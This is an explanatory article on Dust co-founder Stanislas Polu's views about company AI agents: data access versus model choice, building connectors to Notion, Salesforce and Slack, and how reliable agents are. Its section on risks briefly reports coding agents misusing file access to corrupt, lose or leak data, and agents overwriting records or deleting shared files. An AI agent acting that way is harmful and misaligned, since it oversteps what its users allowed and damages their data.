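# Stanislas Polu on AI agents in companies: data access, choice of model and reliability

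## Polu, Dust and the claim that access matters more than the model

Stanislas Polu is a French software engineer and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Dust, a Paris company whose software lets other companies build AI agents. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing and using tools over several steps. Polu studied at the École polytechnique and at Stanford, where he met Gabriel Hubert in 2007. They founded the data analytics company Totems, which the payments company Stripe bought in 2014, according to Tech.eu's *Dust raises $40M Series B to build the “multiplayer” operating system* (2026). After about five years at Stripe, Polu joined OpenAI in September 2019. He told Latent Space's *Agents @ Work*, a podcast interview from November 2024, that OpenAI first hired him as a contractor because he would not leave Paris. He worked there for three years on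 mathematical reasoning, mostly in formal mathematics, where people write proofs as programs and a computer checks every step. He left in September 2022 to start Dust. Hubert, who had been chief product officer at the French health company Alan, is Dust's chief executive.

Polu says that agents at work are limited more by their access to a company's data and tools than by the quality of the model, that companies should be free to switch between model suppliers, and that agents are dependable on some tasks and poor on others that look similar. The claim about access is the oldest of the three, and most of what Dust sells depends on it.

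### What a company agent consists of

In Madrona's *Dust Founders Bet Foundation Models Will Change How Companies Work*, a podcast from a venture capital firm, Hubert gave the example of someone who wants to know how many active users their company has in Ireland. A correct answer requires both the numbers, which are in a production database, and the definition of "active user", which is in a half-page document. Another department wrote that document and may not know the database exists.

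An agent that could answer the question would have five parts, including a model, instructions and tools. The model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, reads and writes text but has no information about what happened in this company last week. An employee writes the instructions in ordinary English, saying where to look, which document to trust and what form the answer should take. The tools are operations that the model can request from outside software, such as a search, a database query or sending an email. In each request, known as a tool call, the model writes what it needs, Dust's software carries it out and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next.

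The tools rely on connectors, the software that lets an agent read from, and sometimes write to, systems such as Slack (workplace chat) or Salesforce (sales records). Connectors are slow to build. The last part is permissions, the rules on which people and agents may see or do what. For instance, an administrator can make an agent wait for a person's approval before it sends an email. Hubert pointed out that in some companies fewer people control access to data than are able to build an agent, so a builder with a good idea may first have to persuade a colleague to grant access.

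For the Irish question, the agent would search for the definition, write a database query that matches it, and report the number. Without the database connector, even the best model couldn't produce the figure. The result is arguably worse if the agent lacked the document containing the definition, because it could still return a plausible number based on the wrong one.

### From GPT-4 inside OpenAI to a product for companies

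Polu's claim started from an observation about revenue. By September 2022 he had used GPT-4 inside OpenAI, about half a year before the public could. In *Dust's Gabriel Hubert and Stanislas Polu*, a 2024 podcast by Dust's lead investor, Sequoia Capital, he called it "crazy useful". OpenAI was already selling a somewhat smaller related model through its API (an interface that lets one program use another), and Polu considered that model better than the one behind the first ChatGPT. Yet OpenAI's revenue at the time was, in his word, "ridiculously" small. He concluded that the missing piece was the product, meaning software that would make the model usable for people.

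He had other reasons to leave. He had begun to doubt that the technology of the day would produce an artificial mathematician, so his own research looked slow. He also thought that if AI reached general human ability soon, this might be the last chance for a person to found a company. He called these motives contradictory, and they do conflict, because the first depends on the models of 2022 being good enough to build on for years and the second on much better ones soon replacing them.

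ChatGPT, released two months after he left, is probably the best evidence for his reasoning. OpenAI put a free chat window on a model not very different from what it had been selling to programmers, and use grew rapidly. This supports the broad claim that product work was missing, but it doesn't show that the missing work was access to data, since ChatGPT launched with no connection to company records. That narrower idea seems to have come in with Dust's second product.

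Dust's first product, in 2022, was a tool for developers. Polu believed from his research years that a sequence of model calls designed around a single example would fit that example and fail on the next. So Dust let developers run a sequence on a dozen examples at once and inspect every intermediate output. A rival, LangChain, won that market, and Polu readily admits that Dust lost badly.

XP1, a browser extension that could read the tabs a user had open, followed in early 2023. In his launch comment on the *XP1* page of Product Hunt, a site where people announce new software, Polu described the main idea as an experiment in "giving access to your data to a large language model assistant". XP1 ran on a small model, much weaker than GPT-4, and he picked tasks it could handle, such as extracting details from a LinkedIn page or summarising a newspaper article. Polu reported using XP1 every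 hour, so a weak model with access to the right page was of some use, at least to him.

By June 2023 the same idea had become a company, Dust. TechCrunch's *Dust uses large language models on internal data to improve team productivity* described connectors that constantly fetched material from Notion (shared notes and documents), Slack, GitHub (code) and Google Drive for an index that a model could use. Dust didn't train its own models. A year later, when it had about 5,000 active users and $1 million in annual recurring revenue, Polu was still making his 2022 argument. He said of companies that "the usage compared to the potential is completely ridiculous," as quoted in Bloomberg's *Sequoia Leads Fundraising In Dust, French AI Startup From Ex-OpenAI Scientist* (2024).

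In May 2026 Dust raised $40 million from investors led by Abstract and Sequoia, which brought its total to more than $60 million. It reported over 3,000 customer organisations and over 300,000 agents. MLOps Community's *Agents & the $40M Bet on Multiplayer AI* (2026), an interview with Polu published that June, gives a count of 51,000 users, which is also Dust's own figure. That is about 17 users per organisation, which is low for a product meant to equip whole companies. But Polu said in 2024 that 60 to 70 per cent of employees at a typical enterprise customer used Dust every week. Both can be true if most of the 3,000 organisations are small firms, single teams or trials.

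### The estimates of November 2024

Polu put numbers on the claim in the Latent Space interview. The hosts asked whether Dust chose its models from public leaderboards or ran its own evaluations, which score models on a fixed set of tasks. Polu answered that Dust had more important things to do. He said that in many places product work "will give you the 80%", while deciding between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo would give "the 5% improvement". He also said, "Right now, we are limited by the infrastructure part", meaning how easily users could connect all the data they needed for their jobs.

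Both percentages were estimates. Polu cited no measurement for either, and he admitted that Dust had yet to do serious evaluations and would have to eventually, "because we still want to be serious people". It isn't clear what the 80% is a percentage of; he seems to have meant something like "most of the benefit", so the two figures don't support a precise ratio between the value of product work and that of model choice. The 5% came from comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo, which were closely related, so it is a guess about the effect of choosing among the top models of the time. It is little guide to the large gap between the small model in XP1 and GPT-4.

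Polu had a decent excuse for the missing evaluations. In formal mathematics he had worked with a checker that could establish definitively whether a proof was correct, but there is no such checker for office work. He said that even a person reading a conversation between an employee and an agent finds it extremely hard to tell whether it went well, since the employee may have left satisfied or may have given up. Dust therefore planned to rely on user feedback. That is reasonable for a company of 25 people, but it means the claim rests on Polu's impressions, although he was well placed to form them.

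Polu told Madrona that Dust's customers had tried it against products specialised for one job, such as customer support, and that Dust won in many cases. One reason he gave was that a support product has access to the support tickets, while an agent on Dust can also read what people wrote about the problem in Slack and Notion. Of everything he has said, this comes closest to a test of the access claim, because the tasks were similar and Dust had more data. But he gave no figures, and he also credited customers' freedom to write their own instructions, so the effect of access can't be separated from the effect of that freedom.

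A more serious difficulty is that Dust mostly picked tasks that models could already do, so it would naturally find its troubles somewhere other than the model. AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023, left nearly all the planning to the model, and Polu said in the Latent Space interview that it "just gets lost". Dust began instead with simple jobs in which the instructions specified which tools to use. When a user gave an agent a vague goal and sixteen tools, he said, the models made mistakes. For the open-ended jobs that Dust put off, the model was the limit, and Polu had conceded to Madrona that the uses Dust could cover depended on what the models could do. His claim is therefore defensible only for tasks already within a model's reach, where access is usually what is missing.

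He sometimes goes beyond the narrow version of this claim. In 2023 he predicted the first billion-dollar company run by one person, and suggested that someone might already have started it. When asked about this in November 2024, he blamed the delay on the lack of products like Dust. An explanation that seems at least as good is that models were too weak to run most of a company. He said himself that year that their reasoning had hardly improved since GPT-4.

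Polu also has a financial interest in access mattering more than the model. Dust sells connectors, permissions and an interface, and buys its models from suppliers. He told Bloomberg he expected those suppliers to compete with Dust more and more. If the model were most of what mattered, customers could go straight to the suppliers. Polu held the belief before he had anything to sell, and left a research job at OpenAI partly because of it. That is some evidence that he is sincere, but his percentages are still not measurements.

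### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows what must be true for the claim to hold. Suppose employees ask an agent 100 questions, 60 of which need internal records. The model correctly answers 80% of the questions for which it has the data and none of the rest. A better model correctly answers 90% of the questions for which it has the data.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Old model (80%) | Better model (90%) |
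|---|---|---|
| No access to internal records | 32 | 36 |
| Access to internal records | 80 | 90 |

Without access, the old model can only attempt the forty general questions, and it gets 32 right. Switching to the better model adds 4 correct answers, while connecting the old model to the records adds 48. On these numbers Polu is right by a wide margin, and the result doesn't depend much on the assumption that sixty questions need internal records. With these two models, access is the better first purchase as long as more than about 11 questions in 100 need those records, which is easily the case in most offices.

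The right-hand column shows that the better model adds 10 correct answers once the agent has access, compared with 4 before. The score is the model's accuracy multiplied by the number of questions it has the data for, so improving either makes improving the other worth more. But a company has only so much data to connect. If Dust has already connected the records for 55 of the sixty questions, connecting the last five gives the old model 4 more correct answers, while switching to the better model gives 9.5. The claim that access matters more therefore applies best to a company that is just starting, and becomes less true as the company connects more of its data.

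Access and model quality also overlap in practice, though the example treats them as separate. In a case study of its customer Dust, Anthropic reported that as its Claude models improved, the number of sources they consulted for a single research task rose from five to fourteen. The figure comes from a supplier, and consulting more sources does not necessarily make answers more accurate. Still, if a better model finds more of what the connectors make available, part of the apparent gain from access is due to the model.

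By 2026 Polu was putting more emphasis on the model, though he still held that access matters. French Tech Journal's *Your Next Coworker Won’t Be Human. Dust Thinks That’s Just the Beginning* quotes him at that year's VivaTech trade fair saying that models, to be useful inside companies, "need access to the company's infrastructure". In the MLOps Community interview he said that agents have to be "very contextful", but also that for most of his own work with agents he wanted the best model. Even on a dull job like filling in Salesforce records, he argued, a stronger model might add "one nine of reliability", such as going from 99% correct to 99.9%, and at some point a person who used to check every entry can stop checking. In the invented example, once the records are connected, the better model cuts the wrong answers from 20 to 10. That halves the work of correcting them, a much larger gain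 than the 5% of 2024 would suggest.

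## Connecting agents to Notion, Salesforce and Slack

Polu said in 2024 that connecting data was Dust's main limit, by which he meant the difficulties that came after a connection worked. Notion, Salesforce and Slack all had APIs, so Dust could access their data, but the difficulty that followed was different for each product.

### Notion

At first, Dust gave the model the passages in its index that best matched a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Models of the time could read only a limited amount of text at once, so Dust had to cut long documents into pieces. A Notion page on refunds might give large customers 60 days under one heading and everyone else 14 days under another. If a cut separates the first heading from the sentence below it, the index holds a passage saying that customers have 60 days, with no sign of which customers. The agent can then give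 a wrong answer even though it found a real passage from the right page. Polu told Latent Space that the pieces had to follow the structure of the page.

Notion also has databases, which are tables that people fill with almost anything. Dust had to work out which ones held figures and which held text, because they call for different operations. To find the total value of signed contracts, an agent has to add up a whole column. Searching by meaning can't do that because it returns only a few rows, but it is the right method for a table of interview notes.

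The podcast's hosts asked why Dust didn't buy its connectors from a specialist. Polu gave the example of Airbyte, a general data-transfer service. He said it did its job of copying Notion into a structured form with all the details of its blocks (the paragraphs, headings and list items that make up a page), but a model couldn't do much with the result, useful as it was for many other purposes. He hadn't found any solution that worked without Dust owning the connection from end to end.

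Polu was defending his own product, but documentation from an unrelated company suggests he had a point. Databricks, which sells a data-analysis platform, offers a general Notion connector that doesn't copy page permissions and, by default, drops blocks nested more than 30 levels deep. Few pages go that deep, but the missing permissions are a much more serious problem for a company agent, because the copy no longer records who may read what. According to Databricks, Notion's API also can't list blocks or comments by when they changed, so the connector fetches all of them again at each update. Anyone who copies Notion through that API has to work around the same limitation. Dust at some point added a tool for checking whether a Notion page was visible and indexed, presumably because customers couldn't always tell.

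### Salesforce

Polu described Salesforce as "basically a database and a UI" that each company arranges as it likes. Every Slack customer has channels, messages and threads, so a connector can be built around them, but companies using Salesforce may record a renewal date in different places or not at all. Dust therefore had no standard Salesforce connector in November 2024. Polu's likely solution was for customers, who knew their own layouts, to write queries in SOQL, Salesforce's query language. Dust would run the queries and give the results to the model. Customers who didn't want to wait could use their knowledge of the layout to build their own connection and push the data to Dust.

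By May 2025 Dust was trying a different approach. Its guide for early testers described an agent that turned a plain-language question into SOQL by itself. Dust says the connection refreshes its list of the company's Salesforce objects (tables) and fields every hour but imports no records. The model writes a query from that list, Salesforce runs it on current data, and the model explains the result. Better models probably helped, but Dust's agents could already query structured databases in 2024, so some of the credit should go to the product work of supplying the list.

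Differences between companies still cause trouble. A useful account summary varies from one business to another, so Dust advises customers to explain in the agent's instructions which custom objects matter. The current tool can read, create and update records, but according to Dust it can't run reports saved in Salesforce. When someone asks about a report, the agent writes its own query, which can return different numbers. Suppose the sales team's report on open deals leaves out renewals and the agent's query includes them. Both totals are added up correctly, but the agent's doesn't match the one on the sales director's slide. As with active users in Ireland, the agent has the data but lacks the definition of the figure. Dust recommends pasting in the report itself or putting the exact SOQL query in the instructions, which is close to what Polu proposed in 2024.

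### Slack and GitHub

Slack messages arrive all day, so an index of them is soon out of date. In 2024 Dust used Temporal, software for running long chains of background jobs, to bring in updates from Slack, Notion and GitHub in what Polu called "semi-real time". He was especially keen on an application he called documentation repair, which would alert the owner of a Notion page when somebody contradicted the page in Slack. This requires Dust to process every message as it arrives, even when nobody has asked a question.

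Polu called maintaining these connections "boring infrastructure work", but valuable in the way that Stripe is valuable for maintaining the pipes for payments. In 2026 he told MLOps Community that Stripe's early plan had been an easily understood grid of countries, payment methods and payout methods to fill in. Dust's list of connectors resembles that grid. The comparison explains why customers would pay someone else to do tedious work, but it mostly leaves out the companies whose software Dust connects to, which can change the terms of access.

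Slack changed its API terms on 29 May 2025. According to Dust, commercial apps had to be listed on Slack's marketplace to keep full access to the API, other apps faced much lower rate limits, and the new terms prohibited bulk indexing. Dust told its customers that the lower limits applied to reading a channel's history and the replies in a thread. Dust could no longer index customers' messages through one shared app. It now requires each customer who wants an index to create its own Slack app, and doesn't offer this on every plan.

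Better engineering at Dust couldn't have prevented this. Polu had partly predicted it six months earlier, when he told Latent Space that software companies don't want agents using their products and would rather have a person click the button. One of the hosts said this was because those companies charge per user.

*Slack Opens Up Conversational Data to Power Smarter AI Agents* (The Letter Two, 2025) described a different route in October 2025, an API that lets agents search Slack conversations live. Slack (2026) announced the API's release in February 2026, together with a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to tools and data. An agent can then search Slack when someone needs an answer, which works well for questions like "what did we decide about pricing?" It is poorly suited to documentation repair, because an agent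 would have to keep searching for contradictions that nobody has noticed yet.

Dust's live search uses the employee's own Slack account, so anything the agent posts appears to come from that employee. Customers who prefer the agent to post under its own name can use Dust's Slack tool with bot credentials, but that tool can't search Slack or reach direct messages. Dust has ended up with three separate Slack apps: one for indexing, one for chat and one for tools.

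Polu wants agents to use these connections to act as well as to read. He told MLOps Community that a piece of work might start in Slack, continue in Dust and end up in GitHub as an issue (an entry in a software project's task list). Hubert gave VentureBeat a fuller example in which several agents read the transcript of a sales call. One updates the sales arguments stored in Salesforce, while another picks out feature requests and sometimes opens GitHub tickets for the small ones.

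Working with an agent is harder in GitHub than in Slack. GitHub comments are plain text, so a person can't watch which tools the agent is using or click to approve a risky action. GitHub also sets its usage limits for human users. Polu therefore treats Slack and GitHub as entry points and tries to bring people into Dust for the rest of the work, which is also in Dust's interest.

### APIs or screens

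An agent could avoid some of these problems by using the same screens as people. Adept, a startup founded at about the same time as Dust, favoured this approach, and one of the Latent Space hosts pointed out that Polu was "completely disagreeing" with Adept's David Luan. Polu thought agents should use an API if one exists. He saw screens as the way to reach old products without an API, and he expected those products to disappear gradually. Most of the software used by his target customers, technology companies with 500 to 5,000 employees, already had APIs.

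He made an exception for the public web, where many sites have no API. Dust used browser automation there. Polu thought the state of the art was "really, really broken", because most products extracted a page's text and gave it to the model. He was excited about companies working on a better method, which converts a page into a compact list of possible actions, lets the model choose one, and carries it out on the original page.

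Some of the disagreement came from the two companies' different businesses. Adept was building its own model and wanted a simulated environment for agents to act in, while Dust's agents worked on live systems that it couldn't simulate. Polu also remarked that Dust was "still standing", but a company's survival is little evidence about APIs. His argument is sound for the customers he described, but it may not hold for a manufacturer with a stock system from the 1990s. Slack's new terms also show that even a modern API is available only as long as its owner allows.

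Polu's view had barely changed by June 2026. He told MLOps Community that people use screens, while agents use "APIs turned MCP turned CLI". A CLI, or command-line interface, lets users control software by typing commands. Polu would happily use one himself for every product he works with.

### From a prepared index to agentic search

He had changed his mind about search. In the same interview he called the need for RAG a "weird moment" that came from how little text models could read at once. Now that they can read much more, he thinks the best way to search company data is to give agents the tools that people use. In this approach, called agentic search, the agent runs a search, reads what it finds, and searches again if it needs to. Polu argues that models learned from human writing and records of human work, so they use tools much as people do. He asks why agents would need a special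 index if people never did. Agentic search takes longer to produce an answer, which he accepts.

Agentic search works well for the refund page because the agent reads the whole page, including both headings, instead of a badly cut passage it could misread. It helps less with the Salesforce report, because even reading every record may not show the agent that the sales team leaves out renewals.

Dropbox went through a similar change with Dash, its workplace search product. Lewis (2025) writes in *How Dash uses context engineering for smarter AI* that Dash started with RAG and moved towards agents once people asked it to interpret documents and act on them. Companies still have good reasons to keep an index, though. In Dropbox's *Engineering VP Josh Clemm on how we use knowledge graphs*, Clemm says that an index lets a company process content in advance, create enriched data that doesn't exist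 in the original apps, and search very quickly. But it also requires many custom connectors, can go stale, and may be extremely expensive to host.

Dust uses both methods. In November 2025, it gave its main agent the ability to browse data sources like a file system and read documents in full, in addition to searching an index by meaning (Dust, 2025). Anthropic's *Dust enables agents to go deeper at lower cost with Claude* still describes a retrieval pipeline at Dust that connects more than 100 data sources. Polu's remark about RAG is therefore better read as a prediction about search than as a description of Dust's current system.

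Polu is now unsure how an agent should get the right context. The basic answer, he said, is to rebuild it in every session with "a gazillion MCP calls". The next stage is to turn everything into skills, which are reusable instructions for particular tasks. He said he had no crisp answer on how much of that work people should do by hand and how much could run automatically. In 2024 his difficulty was getting data to the model at all. By 2026 the agent could reach far more data than it should read for any one task, so somebody or something had to choose what it read.

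### Whether custom connectors keep their value

MCP has made the simplest connectors easy to build. According to Anthropic, Dust's agents can use any MCP-compatible tool without a custom integration for each one. Dust's *Changelog Update* announced six new integrations in 48 hours, including Snowflake (a data warehouse) and Confluence (shared documents). Other companies sell connectors too. Redpanda's *Salesforce Managed MCP Server* describes a ready-made one that can run saved Salesforce reports, which Dust's own tool can't. So having its own connector didn't give Dust the better product in this case, and a connector that only passes requests along is probably no longer worth much.

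Connectors that preserve permissions or keep a large index current are harder to replace, as the Databricks example suggests. Polu is also interested in reducing the need for connectors. He imagines a small company that uses only three features of an expensive business system replacing them with a simple app built inside Dust, with its own small database. Agents could then read and change the data directly.

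People outside Dust also describe integration as the hard part. Mistral AI writes that building agents is getting easier, while finding the right API documentation, handling logins and fixing odd failures remain difficult. This is decent support for Polu because Mistral makes models, although it was presenting its own connectors at the time. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) similarly argues that models are only as good as the context they receive, though Anthropic created the standard it is recommending. Desai, a guest on SE Radio, puts more weight on the model. He argues that MCP wouldn't have succeeded with models like ChatGPT 3.5, because it relies on the model to order tool calls and handle errors.

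These are informed opinions, and we can't tell from them how many failures come from missing data and how many from poor reasoning. A fair test would give a model the same questions twice, once with the right documents and once with only the tools to find them. Errors in the first run would come from the model, and any extra errors in the second would come from the search. It would still be hard to say whether the company or the model caused those extra errors. If an agent overlooks a custom Salesforce field that nobody explained to it, the company gave it too little context, but a stronger model might have inspected the field or asked about it.

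### What wider access puts at risk

The main objection to connecting everything is that each connection gives an agent more to damage or leak, whether it makes a mistake or someone manipulates it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files and corrupting, losing or leaking data. They concluded that users and agents know too little about what an action will do to the files, and have too little control over it. Public reports can't show how often this happens, and the study covers only coding agents. But an agent that can update Salesforce could damage customer records in much the same way.

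According to Anthropic, Dust uses permission-aware retrieval, role-based access and audit logs. Permission-aware retrieval lets an agent find only what its user may see. Role-based access gives people tools and data according to their role, and audit logs let a company reconstruct what an agent did. Hubert told VentureBeat that Dust also separates the right to see data from the right to use an agent.

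How well this works depends on the setup. Dust's Salesforce tool uses personal accounts by default, so an agent can access only the records its user can. An administrator can instead connect one shared account for everybody, which Dust recommends giving only the permissions it needs. If the administrator connects an account with broad permissions for convenience, every user's agent gets those permissions. Even a careful setup limits only what an agent can reach. An agent working for a sales director could still overwrite a thousand records the director is allowed to edit, and the audit log would help only after the damage. Zhong and colleagues want file systems that can undo an agent's changes, which would help more.

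Today a person either has access to a file or doesn't. In the 2024 Sequoia Capital interview, Hubert suggested that an assistant might read a file its user isn't allowed to open and pass on the decisions the user needs without the confidential details. That would be useful in many companies, but the agent would then have more access than its user, and keeping the details secret would depend on the model correctly identifying what to leave out.

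## Automating the weekly team meeting: what agents can do reliably

An agent with access to the right data still has to do the job correctly. The clearest example at Dust is its own weekly team meeting, because Polu described how agents prepared it in November 2024 and again in June 2026. In 2024 a person had to put together the work of several small assistants, but by 2026 a single agent ran most of the process.

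### Two versions of the same meeting

In 2024 Dust's employees posted incidents and newly released features in Slack. One assistant collected a week of these messages into a table for the meeting, while others drew charts of the company's finances. Polu told Latent Space that the assistants worked very well and that the one making the table was "trivially simple". Their instructions were precise, so the models had almost nothing to plan. He wanted a single weekly meeting assistant that would call the others and prepare the Notion page, which he thought would save the company an hour each time it ran. But Dust hadn't yet explored agents that direct other agents, and models still made mistakes when given a vague goal and sixteen tools.

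In the 2026 version, somebody launches an agent on Monday morning, the day before the meeting, with a skill written for the purpose. The agent opens a pod, a shared workspace in Dust where several people and agents work in separate sessions with common files. It creates a session for each slide and writes a draft from company data, such as revenue figures from Metabase (a reporting tool) and product work from GitHub. Then it asks the colleague responsible for that subject what to add or highlight. Around noon on Tuesday it reminds anyone who hasn't finished, and about two hours before the meeting it combines the slides into one presentation. French Tech Journal also reports that eight team leaders review their sections and a manager approves the result.

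Polu told MLOps Community that the meeting now runs "mostly on auto mode", but he gave no figures for how many slides the owners have to correct. Their review is an important part of the design because it means the agent only has to produce a good draft. The head of support, for example, sees the support slide before anyone else does and is the person most likely to notice a wrong figure. Hubert told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that people should ask AI for a draft that saves them time and accept that it won't always be right. Harrison Chase, the chief executive of Dust's old rival LangChain, says in Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents* that research suits agents because it ends in a first draft, and that agents aren't yet reliable enough for much more. The meeting is therefore decent evidence that agents can draft slides and chase colleagues, but weak evidence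 that they can do so unchecked.

### Better models or a better product

Anthropic credits the model for the improvement in Dust's agents. In its case study, the agents went from 4–5 tool-calling steps per run to 8 or more "with no engineering changes", and from five to fourteen sources per research task. Longer chains of calls would help with the meeting. If each of eight sections needs one query and one message, the agent makes 16 calls before it assembles anything.

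Dust did have to change its software, however, which had allowed three tool calls per run by default and eight at most. Polu said that the model would reach the limit and return truncated results. Dust redesigned the loop that runs its agents so that they could make up to 24 calls. It is hard to see how runs could go beyond eight steps under a maximum of eight calls, so either Anthropic counts steps differently or "no engineering changes" applies only to part of the increase. Anthropic also attributes truncated results to earlier models, which became unreliable after a handful of calls. Both explanations may be true, since a low limit makes sense for a model that becomes unreliable after five calls but needlessly restricts one that can manage fifteen.

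The case study is a marketing page from the supplier, Anthropic, which chose the customer and the figures. It doesn't report how often the longer runs ended in a correct result. The number of tool calls doesn't show this either, because an agent that is lost also makes a lot of them.

In 2024 Polu ranked product work far above the choice between leading models, and much of the 2026 meeting's automation comes from product work. Dust requires every feature to be equally usable by agents and people, so an agent can open a pod and start sessions in it. No model could have done that in a product built only for people. The skill matters too. The slides are much the same every week, so the agent has a clearer goal than the vague ones that caused mistakes in 2024. Giving each slide its own session probably also keeps each chain of calls short.

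Still, the ranking looks too low on models for this case. Dust already wanted the single assistant in 2024, but Polu said it started with simpler ones partly because models got lost and partly because he thought customers wouldn't understand anything more ambitious. By June 2026 he was talking about the models "awaking" at the end of 2025. Anthropic reports that AI wrote roughly 30% of Dust's code in early 2025 and now writes between 60% and 90%, depending on the engineer, and that the transition took weeks. Dust's pods can't explain that change, although Anthropic's coding tool, which is a product as well as a model, may explain some of it.

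Dust could test this by running the 2026 skill on a model from 2024, since its users can change an agent's model from a menu. If the old model still produced usable slides, the pod would be the main reason the slides are usable.

### What another nine is worth

In July 2025, Polu and Chase discussed agents on a podcast, The Generalist's *AI Agents Are Here* (2025). The episode notes distinguish workflows, whose steps a person sets in advance, from true agents. They list reliability as the main blocker to ambient agents, which work in the background without waiting for a request, but don't attribute that point to either guest. Polu had raised a different concern in November 2024, when he said Dust's main limit was connecting data. The 2026 meeting agent is partly ambient, since a person starts it on Monday and it resumes by itself on Tuesday.

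In 2026, Polu also gave reliability as his reason for using the best models even on Salesforce records. He said that going from 99% to 99.9%, for example, could let people stop checking the records.

An extra nine of reliability helps more when a job has many steps. If every step has to succeed and failures are independent, the chance that the whole run succeeds is the success rate of one step raised to the power of the number of steps. Anthropic says Dust now supports up to 24 steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a run of that length succeeds about 79% of the time (0.99²⁴).

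| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 8 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 66% | 29% |
| 99% | 95% | 92% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

A weekly job of 24 steps fails about eleven times a year if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and about once a year at 99.9%. The number of steps may also explain why Dust could manage with weaker models in 2024. An assistant that reads one channel and makes one table takes so few steps that 99% per step is enough.

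Real steps aren't independent. If the agent misunderstands which week the meeting covers, every chart will be wrong for the same reason. When failures cluster like this, more runs are free of errors at the same failure rate per step. Suppose that 1% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest are perfect. Each step still succeeds 99% of the time on average, but so does the whole run. If instead no two failures ever fall in the same run, 24 steps with a 1% failure rate each spoil 24% of runs and leave 76% without errors. The true figure must lie between 76% and 99%, and the 79% in the table is close to the low end.

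Agents can also recover from mistakes. Polu said that an agent can usually reverse a bad edit to a file because the edit is still in the text it is working from. But a success rate measured on short runs may not hold at step 20. Polu told Latent Space in 2024 that nothing is worse than a tool call with slightly wrong details, because it drives the whole interaction off course. The calculation is therefore a good argument for wanting another nine of reliability, but not a sound way to predict how often a particular agent will fail.

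Whether a person can stop checking depends on how much work an error would waste. If checking a Salesforce record takes one minute and always catches a mistake, then at 99% accuracy, checking is worthwhile when a missed mistake would waste more than 100 minutes. At 99.9%, the threshold is 1,000 minutes, or about two working days. Few mistakes in a sales record waste that much time, so Polu's argument is plausible for Salesforce. It does depend on a better model raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, and he offered no measurement to show that it would.

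The same reasoning supports making an agent wait for approval before it sends an email, because nobody can take the email back once a customer has read it. Even raising the agent's reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step might not be enough for that. Approvals also reduce the number of steps the agent has to get right in a row. If a person checks and corrects the work after every eight steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get all eight right 92% of the time.

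Polu worries less about the files in a pod. In June 2026 users couldn't yet undo changes to them from Dust's interface, although the storage kept old versions. He admitted that an agent could delete all of a pod's shared files, but he didn't think this happened often.

### Uneven ability

A single success rate also doesn't show how much performance varies between tasks. Polu calls the models "super jagged" because they can be clearly superhuman on one task and hopeless on a slightly different one. He gives this as a reason sessions with agents are messy. People correct the agent so often that they would rather share the result than the conversation that produced it.

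OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) supports him with figures from OpenAI's own research staff. The company's coding agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. (The 79% in the table is unrelated.) A manager who had seen only the first of these technical jobs might have trusted the agents far too much with the second.

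An agent's reliability on one task doesn't carry over to the next, which is a problem for the idea of adding a nine. A company that has stopped checking its Salesforce entries still knows very little about whether it can stop checking its contract summaries. It has to test reliability separately for each task, and again when it changes the model.

### How long a task agents can finish

Polu's other limit was the time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In June 2026 he put it at "a couple hours, let's say a half a day", mostly for coding, and cited the evaluation nonprofit METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the nonprofit first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each agent that relates task length to the agent's chance of success. The usual headline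 figure is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

Polu's number was on the low side even then. In March, Cotra (2026) had reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for the previous model. The 95% interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Polu may have meant tasks that agents complete dependably, which are shorter than those they complete half the time.

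METR updated its estimates in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. As a reading of METR's chart, Polu's figure of half a day was out of date within five months.

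But increases by the same multiple on that chart don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

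Ordinary work also looks harder than the benchmark. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours, up from 13%. An agent with a 50% horizon of a week ought to succeed at well over half of tasks this short. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's researchers chose what to hand over and their tasks may have been less clearly specified than METR's. But a company's tasks are probably more like OpenAI's than like a benchmark, and for them Polu's "couple hours" still seems about right.

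### The reasoning plateau of 2024

These figures would have surprised Polu in 2024, when he told Sequoia Capital that the reasoning ability of models had been "pretty flat" for two years, at about the level GPT-4 had reached by the end of its training. He had predicted a major breakthrough in reasoning for 2024 and acknowledged that it hadn't come. He thought the plateau might not be a basic limit of the technology, since the next generation of models needed enormous clusters of chips, and at that scale some chip is almost always failing. Even so, he expected a tough period in which excitement would fade.

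One of the hosts suggested another explanation, which he attributed to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Progress might be exponential, but outsiders see it only when a new model comes out, so it looks flat in between. This was closer to the truth, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he saw the first results that gave him confidence in scaling up the training of reasoning models in mid-2023, about a year before Polu's remark. Polu had left OpenAI by then. In the same Sequoia interview, he called "Szymon and Jakub" at OpenAI pure geniuses in AI, and Pachocki recalls spending the night of those results at the office with a colleague called Szymon.

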